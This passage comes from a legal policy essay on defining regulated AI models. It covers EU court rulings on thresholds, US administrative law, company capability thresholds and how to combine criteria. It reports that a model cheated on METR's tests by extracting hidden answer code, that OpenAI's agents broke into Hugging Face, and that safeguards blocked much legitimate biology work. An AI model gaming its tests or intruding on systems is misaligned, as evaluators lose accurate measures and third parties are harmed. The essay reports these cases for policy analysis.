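Verfassungsblog (2024) gives the figures as more than 45 million end users, more than 10,000 business users, a market value above €75 billion and annual turnover in Europe above €7.5 billion. Including turnover is probably a mistake. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a detailed account of the case, explains that turnover and market value are alternatives and that ByteDance met only the market value threshold.

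ByteDance based its main argument on its low European turnover. It said that most of its market value came from China and so showed little about its power in Europe. The Commission called this irrelevant. The General Court ruled that the Commission was wrong to do so, because a company may use low EU turnover, with other evidence, to show that its global value overstates its position. But ByteDance had to prove that it could not use its Chinese wealth to grow in Europe, and it had not done so.

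ByteDance also argued that TikTok's users were not locked in, because most used other social networks too. The court answered that using several networks is common, and is to be expected when a newcomer's users already have Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Commission had pointed out that users spent much more time on TikTok than on rival services.

Under the judgment, a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt, and it cannot bring evidence to court that it did not give the Commission first. Both requirements would be difficult for an AI developer, which has to collect its evidence before the model exists. If it leaves something out, a court may refuse to consider it later.

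By analogy with the reasoning about China, a developer might also argue that it trained inefficiently, so its 2 × 10^25 operations produced a weaker model than one would expect from that figure. If a court followed ByteDance, the Commission could not dismiss this argument as irrelevant. But the developer would have to show how the inefficiency limits what the model can do, most likely with test scores.

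ByteDance has appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer told 15 judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). Its argument about the standard of proof matters more for AI. ByteDance contends that a company need only bring evidence that bears on the presumption, after which the Commission must investigate. The Commission replied that it may choose whether to investigate and that the burden of proof stays with the company throughout. Wolters Kluwer's commentator expects the facts to favour the Commission and doubts that ByteDance's reading would lower the standard much. Courthouse News reports that Advocate General Andrea Biondi was due to give the court a non-binding opinion on 15 October, with the judgment to follow later.

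ByteDance also disputes the fairness of the procedure. The Commission sent it a letter with provisional views ten days after the notice, but ByteDance complains that the final decision relied on new facts, some of them from online articles. The General Court accepted that the Commission had never told ByteDance of its view that the company had an "ecosystem" of linked services, but held that the other grounds were enough to support the decision. The AI Act guidelines reduce this risk by promising developers a draft of the decision itself.

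Other companies have rebutted the presumption. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without further inquiry. After market investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing, browser Edge and advertising service. Wolters Kluwer notes that every company whose rebuttal reached such an investigation avoided designation for the service. The decisive step under the DMA has therefore been persuading the Commission to investigate. The AI Act has no equivalent stage. The Commission must accept or reject the developer's arguments, so a plausible but incomplete case could fail under the Act, whereas the DMA would have allowed time to complete it.

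Competitors can also go to court when a company successfully contests its classification. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has challenged the Commission's decision to leave out Edge. If the Commission exempted an AI model, a competitor subject to the full duties might bring a similar challenge.

The Commission has also used the DMA to designate a service below the thresholds. In April 2024 it designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, even though iPadOS had too few users to trigger the presumption. The investigation took nearly eight months, while TikTok's designation took about two. A designation under Annex XIII would probably also be slower than a presumption, because the Commission has to build the case itself.

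### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It has no rebuttal procedure, so companies have disputed their user counts or challenged the law itself.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the other sellers' offers make it an online platform. More than 83 million people used its site each month. Based on the other sellers' share of sales, Zalando calculated that only about 30 million of them should count. In September 2025 the General Court upheld the Commission's figure of 83 million because Zalando could not tell which users had seen the other sellers' offers.

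The same reasoning could apply to training compute. Suppose a developer knows that its chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, some for the final model and some for failed experiments, which the guidelines exclude. If it can show from its logs that the experiments took 4 × 10^24, the model's total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If it has no separate logs, the Commission could try to count everything. However, Zalando's total was known and only its division was in doubt, so the ruling gives much less support for a presumption against a developer that has no total at all.

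Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the systemic risks the DSA addresses and that the law violates rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected the case in November 2025. It accepted that the DSA's duties interfere with that freedom but found the interference justified. It also held that the legislature has wide discretion to decide that platforms of this size may pose systemic risks. Amazon and Zalando both said they would appeal.

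A developer that challenged the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would face the same deference. It would have a somewhat better argument than Amazon, because a count of users measures a platform's reach directly, while compute is only a proxy for capability. The European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also describes the threshold as "currently under review". But the AI Act's presumption is rebuttable, unlike the DSA's threshold, so a court could reasonably ask why a developer with an unusual model had not used the exception.

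Companies have won little relief under either law while their cases were pending. The General Court's president refused to suspend ByteDance's designation on 9 February 2024, although Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation* notes that the court agreed to an expedited trial. Amazon obtained a temporary suspension of its duty to publish a database of advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed that suspension six months later.

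Meta and TikTok did win a challenge on a question of legal form. The DSA lets the Commission charge large platforms a supervisory fee that depends partly on their user numbers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting the two companies' fees for 2023, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The DSA required a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court did not find the method itself unlawful, and it left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

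This may be the most useful precedent for an AI developer close to the threshold. The rules on what counts as training compute, including the one on discarded synthetic data, are in guidelines, which no legislature has had a chance to block. Yet Article 53 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate certain documented facts about a model, including training compute. A developer that crossed 10^25 only because the discarded data counted could argue that the Commission should have used a delegated act. The Commission would answer that the guidelines are not binding and only explain the word "cumulative" in the Act. That answer is weaker if a decision depends on a detail that the Act does not mention. The Commission could avoid the argument by adopting the counting rules as a delegated act.

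### MetLife and the weighing of criteria

The American case closest to an Annex XIII designation comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators, and let it place companies other than banks under stricter supervision if their distress could threaten the financial system. The statute lists ten factors the council must consider when deciding and lets it add others. In December 2014, FSOC designated MetLife, a large insurer.

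MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court in Washington set the designation aside. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed distress and considered only the consequences, without explaining the change. The judge also found that the council had not properly estimated the losses MetLife's failure might cause others and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court has reviewed the judge's reasoning.

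The court ruled against FSOC because it had departed from its published method and ignored cost. The ruling did not bar agencies from weighing several criteria, but a long list of criteria means an agency must explain more findings, each of which a company can challenge. The same statute placed large banks under closer supervision automatically, based on their assets, so a bank above the threshold had much less to dispute.

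If an agency designated AI models in this way, detailed guidance would help developers predict the result, but it would also give them commitments to hold the agency to. Vague guidance would reduce that risk, but developers would learn little from it. Because of the ruling on cost, an American agency might also have to consider what an audit would cost a start-up before designating the start-up's model, unless the statute made cost irrelevant.

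### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, under a precedent called Chevron, American courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if it rests on expertise and has been consistent, but they do not have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

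Suppose Congress imposed duties on "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department read the phrase to cover every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer whose model used 2 × 10^25 could ask a court to adopt a narrower reading. Before 2024 the department would have won if its reading was reasonable. Now the court would decide for itself which reading is best, and it might well conclude that a model far behind the leaders is not a frontier model.

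The result differs if Congress expressly gives the agency the power to define the term. The Supreme Court recognised that a statute can do this, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act gives an Under Secretary of Commerce the power to raise its numerical thresholds. It is less clear who would decide whether discarded synthetic data counts towards the 10^26 threshold, but a court would decide unless the final text gives the agency power over counting rules.

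Whether a particular developer used more than 10^26 operations is a factual question, and courts still tend to accept an agency's factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. A numerical definition therefore makes much of the dispute factual, which favors the agency. Agencies no longer have that advantage when the dispute is over what an undefined phrase means.

Loper Bright interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not govern how California's courts read SB 53 or how New York's courts read the RAISE Act. It also does not apply in the EU.

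### Designation by secret criteria

A developer has little basis for contesting its classification if it does not know the test. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified hacking benchmark, but this is a minor problem because the scheme is voluntary. If Congress attached compulsory duties to the same secret score, a developer could learn that its model was covered without learning why.

The Constitution would probably entitle a developer to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind its designation. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon on national security grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had deprived Ralls of property without due process, because Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its projects. Ralls had no right to the classified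 evidence. A developer would first have to show that designation deprived it of something the Constitution protects, which is less obvious for an audit duty than for a forced sale. If the benchmark questions and the passing score were both classified, the unclassified evidence might not help the developer much.

### Which features survived in court

| Case | What the company attacked | Result | Later history |
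|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls, 2014 | Secret evidence | Company won | Applies to unclassified evidence only |
| MetLife, 2016 | Reasoning under several criteria | Company won | Government dropped its appeal |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Rejection of its rebuttal | Company lost | Appeal heard in May 2026 |
| Zalando, 2025 | The count of its users | Company lost | Company announced an appeal |
| Meta and TikTok fees, 2025 | Legal form of the counting method | Companies won | Commission had a year to correct it |
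| Amazon, 2025 | The threshold itself | Company lost | Company announced an appeal |

The companies that won had mostly attacked how an authority reached its decision, and those that attacked a number or its use lost. This is a small set of cases from two legal systems, and the EU's General Court might have been just as tolerant of a multi-criteria designation as of a threshold. Still, the pattern is a reason to state the threshold and the counting method in binding law. ByteDance and Zalando also suggest that a regulator can put the burden of proof on the company, as long as the regulator considers the company's evidence.

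Fixed numbers did not prevent litigation. Four of the six disputes arose under laws with clear thresholds, and the companies argued instead about what the number should include or whether it fitted their business. This suggests that the first AI lawsuits are most likely to be about synthetic data, modified models and the meaning of "most advanced". The Court of Justice's judgment on ByteDance will matter most for the meaning of "most advanced", because the Commission has adopted the DMA's test for deciding whether a developer has rebutted the presumption.

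## What if tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous?

Anyone with the right records can count training operations or users. It is harder to establish whether a model has a dangerous ability, because tests may be inconclusive even when the developer cooperates fully. AI companies have faced this problem for longer than regulators have, because their safety policies depend on what a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have several times applied stricter safeguards to a model because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. A law could adopt the same approach as a fallback rule, but it would have to define what counts as ruling out an ability, and it should not leave that decision to the developer alone.

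### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold specifies an ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, compares this approach with the alternatives. A risk threshold would limit the estimated probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have data on past failures, but AI has no comparable record. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than training compute is, and capability thresholds have become the most common kind in companies' safety policies. The Forum says that how to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is still an open question.

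The definitions of dangerous capabilities show why testing for them is difficult. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Both criteria require judgment, and the most direct test of the biology criterion would be unethical to run.

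### How a developer decides

Developers therefore start with proxy tests, which measure skills that a dangerous model would need. For its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI matched a benchmark to each skill and set a passing level, which it calls a "canary threshold".

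All three benchmarks are easier than a real attack. One consists of professional hacking puzzles with scripted solutions, another covers only web applications, and the third simulates a network without defenders who might notice the intruder. OpenAI therefore treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High classification.

A small difference in scores can affect how a model is classified. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. That model scored 87% on OpenAI's benchmark for consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but if a statute depended on that score alone, a developer could reasonably argue that the difference was luck.

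Expert trials come closer to real use. Before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI asked the biosecurity group SecureBio to test it. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required an extensive literature search, while an earlier model averaged 1.5. Seven other specialists spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

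Someone has to weigh the evidence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the results. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold in biology and that several small improvements could together take a model past it, a conclusion that no single test result supported.

### Three possible findings

This evidence can lead to three findings. The difference between the two legal rules in the table lies entirely in the last row.

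| Finding | Typical evidence | Law covers a model only if it has reached the threshold | Law covers a model unless the evidence rules that out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model performs the dangerous task, or something very close to it, in a realistic test | Covered | Covered |
| Ruled out | The model fails at a skill the dangerous task requires | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cannot rule out | The model passes the easier tests, but nobody has shown that it can do the real thing | Not covered | Covered |

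If a statute mentions only models that have "reached" a capability, the burden of proof decides what happens when tests are inconclusive. A compute threshold with no rule for missing records has the same gap, but the gap matters more for capability thresholds because tests are often inconclusive even when everyone has kept good records.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without a firm finding that the model needed them. The evaluations in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, and the results did not rule out the danger.

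The ASL-3 safeguards had two parts. Automated classifiers screened conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, supported by wider monitoring and rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters against theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which would make a large model slow to copy. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

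Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. According to Fortune (2025), the classification meant that the model refused more requests and that a system flagged suspicious ones for expert review. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason.

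In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability, so it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. It expected this to affect a very small share of use.

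In the most consequential case, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest cyber level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training.

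OpenAI changed the finding to "reached" on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra two days later, after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Even the Critical label therefore led to conditions on release rather than a ban.

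The two announcements came twenty-five days apart. Under a rule that required a firm finding first, OpenAI could have spent that time developing Astra without the additional controls. It might have tightened security anyway, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but the case shows how a precautionary rule can put protections in place earlier, while a company is still handling a dangerous model internally.

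### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two biological thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating a model as having a capability is useful for a precautionary rule, because the same safeguards apply whether Anthropic is certain the model has the capability or merely can't rule it out.

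For CB-2, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, another of its models, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. This is a reasonable way to rule out that a model has reached the threshold, provided that making a weapon requires the skills the model lacks and that the tests elicited the model's best performance.

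In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was also below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A law that covered models unless the evidence clearly ruled out CB-2 might well have covered Mythos 5.

### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is one reason developers often cannot rule out a danger.

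In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. All 10 pass a proxy test, but so do 27 of the 90 harmless models, because the test is easier than a real attack. A model that fails is therefore not dangerous, while a model that passes has about a 27% chance (10 in 37) of being dangerous. A year later, developers have improved the harmless models enough that all 100 models pass, though those 90 are still harmless. A model that passes now has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Passing never proved that a model was dangerous, and because no model fails anymore, the test can't rule out danger either.

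Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a physical laboratory. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

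OpenAI met a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure. It may also exaggerate that ability if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra clearly outperformed the previous model on it and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. A company can replace such a test in weeks. If a statute named the original ExploitBench, the legislature or an agency would have to replace it, and until then more and more harmless models would pass the old test.

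### One test, three results

A test can also fail to give a clear answer because the evaluator has to choose how to score it. For example, in June METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a measurement of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

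GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table shows the result under each way of scoring such attempts. The last column applies a hypothetical law that covers models with a time horizon above 24 hours.

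| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No, but the interval includes 24 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but the interval includes 24 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes, but the figure is far outside the test's reliable range |

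METR's standard method counts a stolen answer as a failure, which is sensible for measuring useful work because the model has not done the task. But breaking into a grading system is a form of hacking, so under a law concerned with cyberattacks, this method would lower a model's score for showing the skill the law was meant to detect. Leaving the attempts out avoids both crediting the model for work it didn't do and penalizing it for hacking, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

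METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A regulator applying a statute that named only the time horizon could not use other evidence in this way.

A statute that named such a test would have to specify at least the following:

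- The set of tasks and its version, and the success rate that counts.
- Which copy of the model to test. METR had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.
- The tools, instructions and number of attempts. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.
- The treatment of cheating and refusals. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a cautious model does not look incapable.
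- Any human baseline. OpenAI compared models on a 350-question virology test with a human average of 40% in 2025 and with an expert median of 22.1% in 2026. A model scoring 30% would be below one and above the other.
- Whether to use the best estimate or one end of the confidence interval.
- What happens if the evaluator considers the result unreliable.

The NSA's classified cyber benchmark raises the same questions, but developers may never see the answers. A public statute could settle the last two points with a clause like this:

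> A model is covered if its 50% time horizon on the prescribed test exceeds 24 hours. If the 95% confidence interval includes 24 hours, or the evaluator finds the result unreliable, the model is covered unless other evidence rules out a longer time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered at first, even under the scoring method most favorable to it. OpenAI could then present the kind of evidence that persuaded METR, but showing that the model was not far ahead of its rivals would not be specific enough.

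### Should the law cover a model unless tests rule out the danger?

The main argument for such a rule is that proof of danger can come too late. If a laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between two generations of models, a law that requires a positive finding will usually cover a model only once it is obsolete. Like a harsh default for missing compute records, the rule also gives developers a reason to produce evidence, here by paying for better tests. If the possible loss is large enough, the earlier break-even calculation favours coverage even when the chance of danger is small.

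Companies' experience suggests that the rule is workable. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", although it adds that this may not hold for stricter levels. This evidence is limited, however, because the companies chose both the safeguards and when to apply them. If a High finding brought legal duties and fines, a developer would have more reason to decide that it had ruled the danger out.

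#### No test proves absence

Critics can fairly object that a developer can never prove that its model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks on a hacking test. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Even then, an attacker who tried 300 times with a 1% chance each time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone might also find a better way to prompt the model after the tests. Taken literally, "covered unless ruled out" would therefore cover every model forever.

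The law can avoid this by defining what "ruled out" means. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did so for a threshold on automating AI research. Anthropic considered it enough to check for a less demanding ability, reasoning that a model that cannot do the easier thing cannot do the harder one. OpenAI's three cyber tests work the same way, and Anthropic reasoned similarly when it assessed its models for CB-2 and found disqualifying weaknesses. A statute could say that a developer has ruled out a danger if its model fails a prescribed easier test by a set margin, after a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability. Developers of weak models could manage this standard of proof. It would help frontier developers less, because their models increasingly pass the easier tests, but precaution also makes most sense for those models.

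#### Harmless models bear the cost

A precautionary rule will inevitably cover some harmless models, and their users will bear some of the burden. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked about 85% fewer biology requests on that model to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the blocked requests were for work Anthropic was willing to allow. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most of that model's cybersecurity tasks to an older model. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

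These costs are real, but they depend on the duties a law imposes as well as on how it classifies the model. A law could require testing, incident reports and protection against theft when it is uncertain whether a model is dangerous, and restrict users only after a firm finding that it is. Both companies also offer wider access to verified professionals. The Fable 5 case shows that a developer can narrow its safeguards after learning where they go wrong. A statute should let developers do this without first proving that the model is harmless.

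For small developers, the tests themselves would be the larger cost. They should not have to hire virologists to clear a model that is plainly far behind the leading ones. The rule would therefore work best for models that had already exceeded a threshold that is cheaper to check, such as training compute, with capability as one criterion among several.

#### Developers grade themselves

The most serious objection is that the rule depends on a finding the developer makes about its own product. The same company often writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release, and it can also revise the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes how Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2. The definition used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but it now requires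 that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, might arguably have met the old one.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has applied the safeguards it promised. A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

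The obvious reply is to use outside evaluators, and companies already use some. METR and another firm, Frontier Design, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites external testing for its finding on AI research but not for its finding on CB-2. Its current policy also requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances.

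Voluntary evaluation has limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A statute could remove that veto. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, disclose financial ties, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information and is their near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out important deception by the company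 only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

A legislature could still require an independent evaluator, rather than the developer, to decide whether the evidence rules out the danger. It could also treat an inconclusive report as grounds for covering the model. Developers would then have a reason to give the evaluator better access, because an evaluator who saw too little could not clear the model. For now, though, even a favourable report would rest partly on information the developer had chosen to provide.

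## Is one number better than several criteria?

A law based on a single number is easier to predict and enforce, but several criteria can cover dangerous models that the number would leave out. Adding criteria widens the law if a model has to meet only one of them and narrows it if a model has to meet all of them. California's legislature tried both arrangements in the same bill, SB 1047, within a few months in 2024.

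### The case for one compute figure

Heim and Koessler defend training compute by comparing it with the alternatives. They accept that other measures are closer to the harm lawmakers want to prevent, but argue that those measures are available later and are harder to check.

| Measure | Known before training? | Difficulty of measuring | Relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Low | Very crude proxy |
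| Effective compute | Only as an unreliable forecast | High, with no agreed method | As close as the performance measure it uses |
| Capability tests | Only as an unreliable forecast | High | Closer, but still a proxy |
| Risk estimates | No | Highest | Direct |

Effective compute is appealing as a single number because it adjusts training compute for better algorithms. It expresses a model's performance as the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach it. However, researchers disagree about which performance measure to use and when in a model's development to apply it. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

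Heim and Koessler make their argument on the condition that a crude measure triggers only cheap and provisional duties. Suppose a threshold catches 20 harmless models for every dangerous one. If crossing it requires a notice that costs $50,000 to prepare, developers of harmless models spend $1 million for each dangerous model the regulator hears about. If it requires a $5 million compliance programme, they spend $100 million. A threshold that works well for notices can therefore be a poor trigger for expensive safeguards. Heim and Koessler also don't want compute to determine most AI rules, since bias in hiring software and breaches of copyright can come from models of any size.

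### The case for several criteria

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against setting thresholds by training compute alone. It points out that text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, so no single threshold can suit them all. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people come to rely on it.

The report recommends choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt small companies. One worried about misuse can look at tests of dangerous abilities, and one worried about widespread disruption can count users. A law with all three aims would presumably need more than one measure.

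The report acknowledges practical problems with these measures. Experts do not yet agree on which risk evaluations to trust. A company that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it, so a threshold based on users would require another way to monitor the market.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests the more unusual criterion of whether regulators already understand a model. American chemicals law is somewhat similar. The EPA lists substances that companies have made in the United States and counts any others as new. Under this criterion, AI models could leave the frontier category as regulators became familiar with them. But regulators would still need a proxy or a procedure to decide which models are unfamiliar, and compute is an obvious candidate for the proxy.

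Both sides accept compute as a possible first filter, so the remaining drafting question is how to combine it with other criteria. Simple arithmetic helps answer that question.

### What "or" and "and" do to the errors

Suppose a legislature has two tests for dangerous models. Each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The tests are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

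If the law covers a model that meets either test, a dangerous model escapes only when both miss it:

> 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

A harmless model stays outside the law only if both tests clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The law therefore wrongly covers 19% of harmless models.

If the law requires a model to meet both tests, it covers a dangerous model only when both catch it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. It misses 36%. But it wrongly covers a harmless model only when both tests make a mistake:

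> 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The table applies the percentages to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Real criteria are rarely independent, so the tests in the last two rows are correlated. Each test misses 20 dangerous models, 15 of which the other also misses, and catches 90 harmless models, 72 of which the other also catches.

| Design | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | Harmless models covered, out of 900 |
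|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20 | 90 |
| "Or", independent | 4 | 171 |
| "And", independent | 36 | 9 |
| "Or", correlated | 15 | 108 |
| "And", correlated | 25 | 72 |

Correlation pulls both designs back towards the single test. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, the second would change nothing.

With two equally good tests, the error rates of a single test are exactly halfway between those of "or" and "and", whatever the correlation. Adding a second test either way therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the tests are independent and 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, moving from "and" to "or" catches 32 more dangerous models and covers 162 more harmless ones, about five for each dangerous model. "Or" is then better if missing a dangerous model costs more than about five times as much as covering a harmless one. If only 10 of the models were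 dangerous, the ratio would be about 56. The earlier break-even example put the cost of covering a harmless model at $5 million. If missing a dangerous model costs $1 billion, "or" is better in both cases. If it costs $50 million, "or" is better only when 100 of the models are dangerous.

A second criterion corrects the most errors when it fails for different reasons than the first. Parameter counts and training data size add little to a compute threshold, because a developer that increases either usually needs more compute as well. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to catch the most capable models, or user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Capability tests can catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses, though they can miss an ability that the evaluators failed to bring out.

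*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that partly redundant measures can serve as backups. If a developer has no compute records, its chip purchases and electricity bills are useful because they rise and fall with compute. A drafter should therefore look for correlated measures to fill gaps in the evidence, as well as independent measures to correct errors.

A developer that hides its figures can escape a rule that joins its criteria with "and", because the regulator must prove every criterion to cover the model. If the rule uses "or", the regulator needs to prove only one.

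### SB 1047 before and after its amendments

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of "covered models" to write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down in place before they began training it, and to assess its risks before releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

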